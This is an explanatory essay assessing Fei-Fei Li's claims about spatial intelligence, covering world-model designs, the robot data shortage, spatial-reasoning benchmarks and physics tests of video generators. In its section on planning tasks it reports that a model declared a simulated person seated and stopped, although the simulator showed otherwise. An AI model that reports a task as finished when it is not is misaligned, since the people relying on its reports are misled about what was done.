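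In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford, where Li teaches, showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure on gravity was avoidable. They found that dividing coordinates into bins had damaged the model's representation of space. Each bin starts out as an unrelated symbol, so the model has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had only a rough map, with an R² of 0.86 between the learned and true coordinates. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

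They made three changes. They used plain numbers in place of bins, and they added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up and send the planet into the sun. These two changes gave accurate orbits, but the model was still closer to Kepler than to Newton. When it was given 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change was to give it only the last two positions, which are enough to work out a velocity. Newton's law then gives the next position. With this change, the ellipse became harder to read from the model, and the force became almost perfectly readable (R² of about 0.999).

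This is evidence for Li's view that the design of current models makes spatial tasks needlessly hard. It is also evidence against treating missing data as the whole explanation, since positions alone contained enough information about force once the design was right. But the researchers already knew the answer. They chose two positions because Newton's law needs two, and they knew which quantity to look for. The model also did not write down an equation. The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it, even though it captured less of the physics.

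Li's statement about Newton was too broad. As Vafa and colleagues note, other researchers had already recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, using a neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Her statement is more defensible if it refers to general-purpose models that have no physics built in.

### LeCun's alternative, and the case for scaling up

Yann LeCun agrees with Li that language models are not enough, but disagrees about what a world model should produce. According to Fortune (2026), he told a podcast that the term is becoming a buzzword and that he uses it to mean something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

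A video generator has to fill in every pixel of the next frame, including details that robots don't need and nobody can predict, such as the exact pattern of light on spilled coffee. In LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder E first turns the current image x into a short list of numbers, E(x). A predictor P uses that list and an action a to forecast the list for the next image, x′. Training reduces the difference between P(E(x), a) and E(x′). The encoder can then leave out the glints and keep the position of the cup. But it could also make prediction easy by giving every image the same list, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

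Li wants the scene itself as an output, but she played down the disagreement in her interview with TMTPost, saying that a universal world model will need both kinds of representation. Much of the difference comes from what each system is for. A film director or an architect needs a scene to look at, so LeCun's list of numbers is useless to them, while a robot that only has to catch the cup may not need the scene. If robots turn out to work well with abstract predictions, Li's claim that AI needs spatial understanding would still hold, but the case for getting it by generating explicit 3D worlds would be weaker.

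The researchers who expect large multimodal models to be enough have a reply to both of them. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that a language model already is a world model of a restricted kind, because "world model" names a class of systems with states, actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next, and not a particular design. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) shows how far next-token prediction could stretch. Write a robot's experience as a sequence of state s, action a and next state s′. The probability of the whole sequence is

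P(s, a, s′) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

A model that learns to continue such sequences learns both the second factor, which specifies what to do in a given state, and the third, which is the core of a world model as Li defines it. A single network can learn both from one training objective.

I find no flaw in the mathematics, but it assumes that somebody has the sequences.

Ordinary text and video rarely record actions alongside their results. According to the same introduction, language models predict the consequences of actions better after explicit training on records of interaction. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes the models as often "reactive rather than truly predictive" and reports failures when they have to track a changing situation over several steps. The case for scaling up therefore faces the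 same data shortage that Li describes.

A model trained on camera images and joint movements as well as words is no longer a language model in the ordinary sense. Li made this point to Zhao (2025) in *I believe in humanity, not AI*, saying that if people call every digital representation "language", "there's nothing left for me to argue about". Her reported claim that language models alone will never produce real robots is therefore harder to refute than it sounds, because the most likely counterexamples would not count as language models alone.

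### Counting the data

By April 2026, Li was telling interviewers that "the hardest part is data", according to The Cryptonomist (2026). Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, had quantified the shortage in a 2025 Science Robotics article, *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics*. The 100,000 years is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model.

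Round figures give the same result. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about 780 million hours to read them, or 89,000 years without sleep. Playing back 10,000 hours of robot data, a large collection in 2024, would take less than fourteen months.

Teleoperation alone can't close a gap of that size. An operator who steers a robot for 40 hours a week produces about 1,900 hours of data a year, so producing 780 million hours would take about 400,000 operators working full time for a year.

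But an hour of reading and an hour of robot movement are not equivalent, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, at four bytes each. Poor-quality video, compressed to one megabit per second, reaches that size after about 130,000 hours, or 15 years, so the gap almost disappears when measured in bytes. Counting bytes overstates how much information video contains, because most of them repeat what was in the previous frame. But a four-year-old who has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, less than two years, can pick up a cup, which suggests that the reading-time comparison overstates the gap. Evolution gave the child a head start that a robot lacks, but Goldberg's figure does not show that a robot needs as many hours of practice as a language model needs of text.

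Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then let them collect data while they work. Li's is to combine web video, simulation and real-world recordings, as she described at Cisco. Web video covers an enormous variety of objects and places but lacks forces and motor commands. Simulation supplies every force and position exactly, but its physics may be wrong. Recordings from real robots have the right physics and commands but are slow and expensive to make.

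Other robotics researchers favour similar mixtures. Jim Fan of Nvidia combines the same three sources, according to Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang's Prediction*. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the robotics company Physical Intelligence put more weight on real data. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they say that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the complexity of physical environments, and that varied data is critical. Li also sees simulation as a complement to real data, for situations where real data is hard to collect, according to StationLM's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, a summary of a conversation she recorded in July 2026. None of these people is neutral, since their companies have each invested in a particular mixture.

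### Does more robot data help predictably?

Language-model developers could justify spending heavily on data because they knew roughly how much it would improve their models. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as data and model size increase. If robots follow a similar curve, money and time can fix the data shortage, but otherwise even 100,000 years of data might not be enough.

The startup Generalist AI reported such a curve in November 2025 in *GEN-0*, which describes a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data. The company trained models on different amounts of this data, adapted them to particular tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next action in recordings they had not seen. The error followed a power law, proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data and α is a constant. A power law makes progress predictable, but large improvements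 can still require far more data. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

Generalist also compared models of different sizes, which Li did not do in her Cisco argument. Models with about one billion parameters eventually stopped improving with more data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. This contradicts the strongest version of her third claim, that model size will not limit progress. At least in this range, developers need both more data and larger models.

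The 270,000 hours amount to about 31 years, so by Goldberg's measure the text data was still nearly 3,000 times larger. Generalist said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would need about 1,500 years to reach 780 million hours. If the rate doubled every year, it would need between ten and eleven years. Li's forecast of decades for general-purpose robots therefore depends a good deal on whether collection keeps accelerating and whether robots need anywhere near that much data.

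Generalist measured errors in predicted actions, but a lower error does not guarantee that a robot completes more tasks. *EgoScale* (2026), by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, found that models with lower errors also did better on a real robot with a many-jointed hand. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, with estimates of how the wearer's hands moved. The error fell by about the same amount each time the quantity of video doubled. Before the robot tests, they adapted the model to the robot using a much smaller amount of matched human and robot data.

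This result fits Li's November essay better than her talk. In the essay, she described video as plentiful but spatial information as hard to extract from it, whereas in the talk she emphasized scarcity. People use their hands all day, and filming them is far cheaper than steering robots. Hand tracking also supplies part of what she told Rachitsky was missing, because it records actions in 3D. But camera tracking captures where the fingers went and not how hard they pressed, so it still can't distinguish the grip on the full cup from the grip on the empty one.

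## Tests of multimodal models on distance, direction and layout

The easiest part of Li's first claim to test is whether models understand distance, direction and layout, because a camera records where a cup is but not how hard a hand grips it. Researchers show a multimodal model a film or a few photographs of a room, ask it questions, and compare its answers with measurements of the real room. Li helped create two of the best-known such tests, and recent results on one of them contradict her bluntest statement about current AI.

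### How VSI-Bench works

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-authored, introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors, including homes, offices and factories. The videos came from earlier projects that had scanned the rooms in 3D, so the team already had the size and position of the objects. A program inserted this information into question templates for seven of the eight tasks, and people wrote the routes for the eighth. Reviewers then answered the questions without seeing the answer key, and the team traced any mistakes they flagged to their source.

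Four tasks concern layout: counting objects, picking the object nearest to another, giving a direction, and filling in the turns on a route. Three require measurements: the size of an object, the area of a room, and the distance between two objects. The last is to give the order in which things first appeared. In a typical direction question, the viewer is beside the stove, facing the television, and the model must say whether the stool is to the front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right. The camera may never have been in that position, so the model has to work out the layout of the room and then where the stool would be from there.

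Multiple-choice answers are right or wrong, but a measurement can be nearly right. For numerical answers the team uses mean relative accuracy, which applies ten thresholds θ, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The score is the share of thresholds for which

|answer − truth| / truth < 1 − θ.

If the true distance is 4 metres and the model answers 3.5, the relative error is 0.5/4, or 0.125. The answer passes the 0.85 threshold, which allows errors below 0.15, but fails the 0.90 threshold, which allows only errors below 0.10. It therefore passes eight of the ten thresholds and scores 0.8. An answer of 2 or 6 metres scores 0.

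People averaged 79 percent on 400 of the questions, with unlimited time and replays. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models tested, scored 48.8 percent on the same questions. These results date from December 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no longer a leading model.

Scores differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. People scored between 94 and 100 percent on layout and order but much lower on measurements, where Gemini came close to them on room size and absolute distance. Yet even strong models did barely better than always giving the most common answer when they estimated absolute distances, gave directions or planned routes. Because people are also poor at estimating distance, a model can score close to them on that task and still barely beat this baseline.

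Yang and colleagues also examined 163 of Gemini's wrong answers by hand. They attributed about 71 percent of the errors to spatial reasoning, and the rest to misidentified objects, faulty logic or misunderstood language. In one case, the model followed the camera's movement instead of the room's layout. The camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model concluded that someone walking from the door to the bed should turn right to face the window, when the correct turn was left.

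### Reasoning in words and drawing maps

Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" lowered Gemini's average score on VSI-Bench by about 4 points, although such prompts often help language models with hard problems. A method in which the model drafts several plans and votes on them lowered the average by about the same amount, and taking the majority answer from five attempts lowered it by 1.1 points. On a general video test, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score from 77.2 to 79.8, so the harm was specific to the spatial questions.

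Drawing a map worked better. The team asked Gemini to place the objects in each video on a ten-by-ten grid. The distance on its map was correct to within one square 64 percent of the time for objects close together, but never for the objects furthest apart. The model apparently pieced together small areas of a room without combining them into one layout.

Even so, when Gemini drew such a map before answering, its accuracy at picking the nearest object rose from 46 to 56 percent. With the correct map it reached 66 percent, and with a correct map on a finer grid, 78 percent. So it had trouble both making the map and reading it. The percentages are all even, which is consistent with a test on the fifty nearest-object questions in the smaller set. If so, the ten-point gain is only five questions. The accuracy of LLaVA-Video-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 40 to 32 percent when it drew a map.

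The result fits Li's view that language is the wrong medium for spatial problems, but it has not held up well. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which Li also co-authored, repeated the comparison on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Reasoning in words raised the model's accuracy from 37.8 to 40.5 percent, while giving it a correct map lowered accuracy to 32.0 percent. Training made far more difference than prompting. Training the model to draw a map and then reason about it raised accuracy to 57.8 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.3 percent.

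### Imagining unseen views

Wang and colleagues ran these experiments on MindCube, their benchmark of 21,154 questions about 3,268 images. Each question comes with a few photographs from different viewpoints and asks about something outside the current view, such as what is behind the viewer or what they would see after turning left and walking forward.

The questions come in three settings. In "rotation", the camera turns on the spot. In "around", it moves around a group of objects, so some hide others, and objects side by side in one picture are one behind the other in the next. In "among", each photograph shows the same central object in front of a different neighbour, and the model has to work out where the neighbours are relative to each other.

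Random guessing gets 32 percent of the questions right, and none of the 17 models in the original comparison reached 48 percent. GPT-5 averaged just under 48 percent, but its results were very uneven. It answered 93 percent of the rotation questions correctly, which require keeping track of a room while the camera turns. It got only 34 percent of the "among" questions right, which require combining views from several positions into one layout, and guessing gets 32 percent of those.

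### Was "rarely better than chance" true?

In November 2025, Li wrote that the best multimodal models rarely beat chance on distance, orientation and size. A month earlier, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, had published a broad comparison of such models on eight benchmarks. They adjusted the scores for guessing:

adjusted score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

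Random guessing therefore scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. GPT-5 scored above zero on all eight tests and averaged 43, while people averaged 86. Its lowest score was 20, on MMSI-Bench, where questions require combining several images and people scored 96. Its highest was 78, on CoreCognition, a test of basic concepts on which people scored 79. On MindCube-Tiny, a selection of 1,050 MindCube questions with a more even mix of the three settings, GPT-5's adjusted score of 35 corresponds to about 56 percent correct, compared with about 94.5 percent for people.

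Cai and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 had reached human level on tasks that involve measurement or the placement of objects within a single view. It remained far behind humans at reconstructing shapes, taking another viewpoint, and folding or assembling things.

Li's statement was therefore false as a general description when she published it. The leading model did best in the area that includes distance and size, two of her three examples. Her statement was true of some harder tasks, such as MindCube's "among" questions. It would have been fairer a year earlier, and it fits the 2024 models tested in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, which scored near chance on several tasks, including mental rotation and mazes, both of which appear in Li's list.

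It was also false in February 2026, when GPT-5 had been out for half a year. In tests from later that spring and summer, models scored well above chance. In *SpatialCLI* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.2 percent on MindCube and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.3. On *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), whose questions come partway through a video and must be answered from what the model has seen so far, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.2 percent, compared with 31.3 for random answers and 92.2 for people. Li's claim at Cisco that models lack a *reliable* understanding fits these scores much better than the claim in her essay.

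### The models of late 2026

Today the statement is wrong. In *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several of the newest models on MindCube-Tiny in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 84.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.9, both at a setting that limits how long they reason. Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 90.6. Astra got 78 percent of the "among" questions right, while GPT-5 had scored close to chance on them. People score about 94.5 percent, so Astra still makes nearly three times as many mistakes as they do, and Hy4 makes fewer than twice as many.

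Other tests show a wider gap between models and people. *MindTopo* (2026) covers knots, enclosure, and whether things are connected or separate. On its easy questions, Astra scored 76 percent for reasoning and 82 for planning, while people scored 94 and almost 100. Models are improving quickly on this test too. Astra averaged 59.5 percent on reasoning overall, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 24.3. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people averaged 88 percent on varied spatial tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 61 when it answered in words, and an image generator that answered by drawing averaged 54.

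| Date | Test | Source | Model | Score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | VSI-Bench, 400 questions | Yang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.8 | 79 |
| October 2025 | MindCube-Tiny | Cai and colleagues | GPT-5 | 56 | 94.5 |
| June 2026 | OVO-S-Bench | *OVO-S-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 92.2 |
| July 2026 | SpatialGen-Bench | *Show, Don't Tell* | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 87.8 |
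| September 2026 | MindTopo, easy reasoning | *MindTopo* | GPT-6 Astra | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| November 2026 | MindCube-Tiny | Fu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 84.2 | 94.5 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so only the two MindCube rows, which use the same questions, can be compared to measure progress. The human score in the last row is the one from October 2025.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested the newest models on spatial questions from several benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 71.6 percent right, Astra 69.4, Claude Opus 5.5 67.5 and Claude Fable 62.0. All ten models in the study did well at telling left from right and at saying which of two things was nearer to the camera. When a question called for a number, Gemini 4 was off by 17 percent on average and Astra by 21. A single answer off by 17 percent would score 0.7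 under VSI-Bench's rule.

The team also made its own scenes to separate different kinds of error. Astra put objects in the right order of depth 96 percent of the time, and its depth estimates had an average error of 10 percent. Gemini 4's error was 30 percent, but it fell to 6.5 percent after the researchers multiplied all its estimates for a scene by the best single factor. Gemini had the proportions of the scene nearly right but the overall scale wrong, consistently placing things too near. Scale is ambiguous in an image because a small cup nearby can look the same as a large one farther away. An error of scale hardly matters when describing a room, but a hand reaching for a cup a metre away would stop 30 centimetres short if the estimate were 30 percent too low.

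The models had more trouble when the camera moved. With a fixed camera, Astra and Gemini 4 both detected all fifty cases in which an object had moved between two pictures. When the viewpoint also changed a lot, Astra missed 26 of the fifty and Gemini missed 37. Neither reported movement where there was none. Both models' estimates of how the camera had moved were off by more than a metre on average. A robot's camera moves whenever the robot does, so this weakness affects ordinary use.

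The evidence on distance is inconsistent, however. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), Astra correctly answered 98 percent of questions about height and 92 percent about depth, but only 27 percent about distance. If each question had four options, guessing would score about the same on distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did better both on distance, with 33 percent, and overall, with 74 percent compared with Astra's 72. The large gap between the distance and depth results suggests that "distance" covers several abilities, and that the wording and choice of answers matter considerably. It also means that a version of Li's remark holds for particular tests, though not as a general rule.

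### Cause and effect

Li also wrote that models can't "predict basic physics". Questions about a filmed room can't settle this, because nothing in the room responds to the model. Huang and colleagues included 157 planning tasks that test a coarse form of cause and effect. The model chooses actions in a simulated home or laboratory, receives the results and chooses again. For example, a task to heat an object and put it in a particular place counts as a success only if the simulated object ends up hot and in that place, regardless of whether the model reports that it has finished.

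Astra completed 80 percent of the tasks, compared with 70 percent for Gemini 4, 64 percent for Fable and 48 percent for Opus 5.5. Some of the tasks involve no pictures. After the researchers removed two groups of tasks, one purely in text and one using symbols, the success rates were 67 percent for Astra, 60 percent for Gemini 4 and 33 percent for Fable.

The failures show models treating an action as if it had achieved its intended result. One model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but the task required the tub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate place. Another model made the same mistake but moved the soap after detecting that the goal was still unmet. In eight tasks the model had to make a simulated person sit down, and all ten models failed every time. In one of these tasks, Gemini 4 walked the figure to a couch, issued the sit command, reported that the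 figure was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check found that the figure was not seated.

A success rate of 80 percent strongly suggests that these models have some grasp of what actions do. But the simulator handles most of the physics. A command to clean the soap cleans it, and the model never has to predict whether wet soap will slip out of a hand. The planning tasks therefore provide evidence about whether models know the familiar consequences of everyday actions, but little evidence about whether they understand forces, friction or balance.

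### Answering without looking

A high score may also overstate what a model understands about space. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can answer much of VSI-Bench without seeing the video. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Objects such as dishwashers are nearly all the same size, so a model can estimate their measurements from general knowledge.

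The team trained a text-only model on four fifths of the questions and their answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been tested. The model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 percent without any video. The team also trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from the same templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 percent with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 percent without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on seeing the video.

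Partial credit raises the score a model can get by guessing. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ReVSI*, found that always answering "2" scores 62 percent on VSI-Bench's counting questions, although "2" is correct for only 53 percent of them. Partial credit probably explains the difference. If there are three chairs, for example, the answer "2" is off by one third and still earns 0.4 of a point.

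Brown and colleagues removed the 54 percent of questions that were easiest to guess. On the rest, the trained video model scored 48.7 percent with the video and 32.0 percent without it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. But the filter also changed the mix of questions, cutting 86 percent of the medium-difficulty direction questions and only 2 percent of the easy ones.

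This objection is most damaging to small models trained specially for spatial questions. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) describes one, built on a four-billion-parameter language model, that scores 73.0 on VSI-Bench, close to the human average of 79. Cai (2026), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, reports that another small model scores 85.7 on MindCube, slightly more than Astra. *ReVSI* corrected VSI-Bench's errors and balanced its answers, and found that specially trained models had gained much less from their training than the original benchmark suggested. It also tested models on videos from which every frame showing the object in question had been removed. The correct count was then zero, but many of the specially trained models still gave a higher number.

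The effect seems smaller for general-purpose models. GPT-4o got 34 percent of VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions right without the video. On *OVO-S-Bench*, a text-only baseline scored 37 percent, 22 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing alone can't account for scores like these, so the verdict on Li's sentence doesn't change. Testing Astra on MindCube without the pictures would show how much of its 84 percent score depends on them.

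A model can also process the pictures without building the layout that the question is meant to test. Fu and colleagues examined this with probes, the method used to find the board inside the Othello model. They tried to read the 3D position of points in each photograph from the internal numbers of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. They recovered 61 percent of the points in the first photograph but 11 percent in the others, where the model could place points only by relating one view to another. Training on spatial questions raised the model's MindCube-Tiny score from 46 to 77 percent, but the share of points recovered from the other photographs rose only to 16 percent.

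The researchers then gave the model additional tokens and trained those tokens to encode the positions of the cameras and of points in the scene. The recovered share rose to 65 percent, and the MindCube-Tiny score rose to 88 after reinforcement learning. Additional tokens without this geometric training changed scores by at most 1.24 points. These results directly support Li's suggestion that tokens with a three-dimensional layout would make spatial tasks easier. They don't show that large models need such tokens, since Hy4, a general-purpose model, scored even higher. Outsiders can't check whether Astra combines its views, because the probe requires access to a model's internal numbers.

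### Tools, frames and time

Other features of these tests make models look worse than they are. Many models receive only 16 to 64 frames from a video, but the VSI-Bench team wrote its questions for the full video. According to *ReVSI*, a model with fewer than 32 frames often has to answer questions about objects that appear in none of them. The answer key was also wrong in places, because the 3D scans had missed or mislabelled objects clearly visible in the video. After the *ReVSI* team fixed both problems, open models' scores fell by as much as 40 percent, but the commercial models it tested scored the same or higher, so the original benchmark had underrated them.

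More visual input doesn't always help. Showing Gemini 1.5 Pro the same video twice raised its VSI-Bench score from 48.8 to 50.9, but when Wang and colleagues inserted extra views between MindCube's photographs, their small model gained only 0.1 points. A token limit can also lower a score. In Huang and colleagues' study, Gemini 4 correctly answered four difficult questions about direction in videos in only six of twenty attempts (30 percent). It answered wrongly in four attempts and reached the token limit before answering in the other ten.

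Most tests also forbid tools. *SpaceMCP* (2026) connects a small, cheap Gemini model to software that measures the scene and returns the numbers. The combination scored 71.8 overall on VSI-Bench and 88.3 on its absolute-distance questions, where the best system without this software scored 53.4. It did badly at counting, scoring 46.2 against 82.1 for a specially trained model, so the software helped most where it could return the requested quantity directly. Comparing these results with the human average is unfair because the people had no measuring tools. But a robot can carry a depth sensor, so there is little reason to exclude one when testing what a machine can do.

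This weakens Li's claim more if it is about complete systems than if it is about models. Systems that use tools can also be slow. Fu and colleagues timed one built on Qwen3.5-4B. It got 57 percent of MindCube-Tiny right, compared with 46 percent for the model alone, but took 112 seconds per question. An architect measuring a room can wait that long. The version with geometric tokens needed no tools and answered in 1.4 seconds, still more than three times as long as a cup takes to fall from a table.

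## Experiments on generated video: does a convincing picture obey physics?

Li's second claim at Cisco was that a model can produce convincing images without understanding the space they show. Researchers can test this more strictly with video generators than with question-and-answer benchmarks. A generator that continues a film of a sliding cup has to show one particular outcome, which researchers can compare with what the real cup did.

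### How a generator makes a frame

Most video generators are diffusion models. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a typical design, based on OpenAI's Sora, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. One network compresses a clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, and software cuts the grid into patches that cover space and time. In training, a program adds random noise to the patches, and a second network learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise, supplies the opening frame or frames as a guide, and runs the second network repeatedly until the noise is gone. The first network then turns the patches back into pictures.

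This procedure doesn't require a list of objects with their positions, weights and speeds. The network is trained to produce clips that resemble real footage, and a cup that slides off a table and falls looks right whether or not the network has captured anything about friction. The network may still form an internal record of where things are, as the Othello model did with its board, but the design doesn't guarantee one. Text prompts make it even harder to tell whether it has. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple in the video may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

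Google DeepMind's Genie 3, an interactive video generator, builds each frame from the previous frames and the user's last action, without an explicit 3D model, according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025). When a user looks away from a table and back, the cup on it reappears correctly only if the frames that showed it still influence the new one. Otherwise the model puts something plausible there. Small errors can also build up. If each frame showed the cup 0.1 percent larger than the last, nobody would notice the change from one frame to the next, but at 24 frames a second the cup would be more than four times its original size after a minute.

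*WorldModelBench* (2025) scores videos on five rules, which its developers chose partly because generators often broke them. Objects should not move without a force, change shape for no reason, pass through one another or float, and liquids should flow naturally.

### Real events, continued by a model

Several earlier tests of physical prediction, including Physion (2021), which Li co-authored, used simulated scenes. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues objected that such scenes look unlike the natural footage that generators learn from, so a model might fail because the style is unfamiliar. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 real events. In one, a rubber duck placed in the middle of a chain of falling dominoes stops the chain halfway. A model that only imitates typical domino videos would show the whole chain falling.

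Three cameras recorded each event twice, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or just the last frame of that segment if it accepts only a single image. Most models also receive a description of the scene that leaves out the result. The model then generates the next five seconds.

To score the result, a program marks the pixels where something moved and compares the real and generated videos:

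overlap = (pixels with movement in both) / (pixels with movement in either).

If movement covers 100 pixels in each video and 50 of them coincide, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Two other versions of this measure account for when the movement happened and how much there was, and a fourth measure compares the frames pixel by pixel. Two real takes of the same event have an average overlap of only 0.68, so the researchers scaled the combined score to give a second real take 100.

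The best model, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. It did well on paint smearing across glass. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and failed when somebody lowered a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame of its video looked realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

To measure realism separately, the team showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. Sora's videos were the most convincing. Gemini identified them correctly 55.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across all eight model versions, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

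These results are good evidence that a generated video can look convincing and get the physics wrong, but much weaker evidence that visual realism and physical accuracy are unrelated. With only eight data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Sora also lost points for inserting cuts, although the prompt asked for a fixed camera. The scoring treats the filmed outcome as the only correct one, so a generated ball loses points if it bounces in a different but physically possible direction.

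In a later audit, *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) judged 69 of the 198 test descriptions unclear and found movement unrelated to the experiment in 59 of the recordings. One description said that a tennis ball rolled towards a rubber duck but didn't give its speed, so a model could reasonably show the ball stopping before it reached the duck. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and gave every clip equal weight. On the corrected test, six newer models scored between 25.3 and 34.8, on a scale where a second recording of the real experiment still scores 100.

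The team also scored these models with the original method, so the results can be compared with those from 2025. All the models below worked from a single picture.

| Model | Source | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Motamed and colleagues, 2025 | 10.0 | – |
| Runway Gen 3 | Motamed and colleagues, 2025 | 22.8 | – |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | Rädsch and colleagues, 2026 | 42.8 | – |
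| Sora 2, April 2026 | Rädsch and colleagues, 2026 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Rädsch and colleagues, 2026 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Rädsch and colleagues, 2026 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Grok Imagine | Rädsch and colleagues, 2026 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Wan 2.2 | Rädsch and colleagues, 2026 | 35.4 | 33.5 |

Sora 2's Physics-IQ score fell by 30 points in six months, although the product's name and the prompts stayed the same. Better prompts then doubled the score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A single score therefore depends on how well a model follows instructions and when it was tested, as well as how well it predicts physics.

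Models have nonetheless improved. SourcePulse's *physics-IQ-benchmark by google-deepmind* lists 62.6 as the highest score on the original test's public leaderboard, more than twice the best result of January 2025. Rädsch and colleagues note that some developers have optimised their methods for this benchmark, so the increase may overstate general progress. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which collected human ratings of videos from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and other models, also describes recent models as markedly more capable than those in the first study.

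So Li's claim was accurate in February 2026. Even with carefully written prompts, the models the auditors tested that spring still scored much closer to zero than to a second real take.

### Collisions with known laws

Physics-IQ can't show why a model succeeds. A generator that correctly predicts a splash may have learned how water behaves, or its training data may have included a very similar splash. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right for a commercial model. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models on simulated videos, so they knew exactly what was in the training data.

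The simplest videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. The models saw the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program measured the balls' speeds in the generated video. For constant motion, the best-trained model had an average error of 0.012 when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range of its training data. The measuring program had an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

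More data didn't consistently help with the unfamiliar cases. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, a mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Larger models did no better.

Follow-up experiments suggest that the models copied the most similar training example. The researchers trained one model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When given a ball moving at medium speed, the model tended to generate video in which the ball sped up or slowed down to match the training data, which breaks the law of inertia. Once the researchers narrowed the gap between the two speed ranges, the model generated the speeds in between correctly. Another model, trained on fast balls travelling in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball that was moving right turn round and go left.

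A third experiment tested which features mattered most when the model matched a new case to a similar training example. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model was given blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the blue balls turned into squares and the red squares into balls. Colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this ranking may explain why video generators have trouble keeping an object's shape constant.

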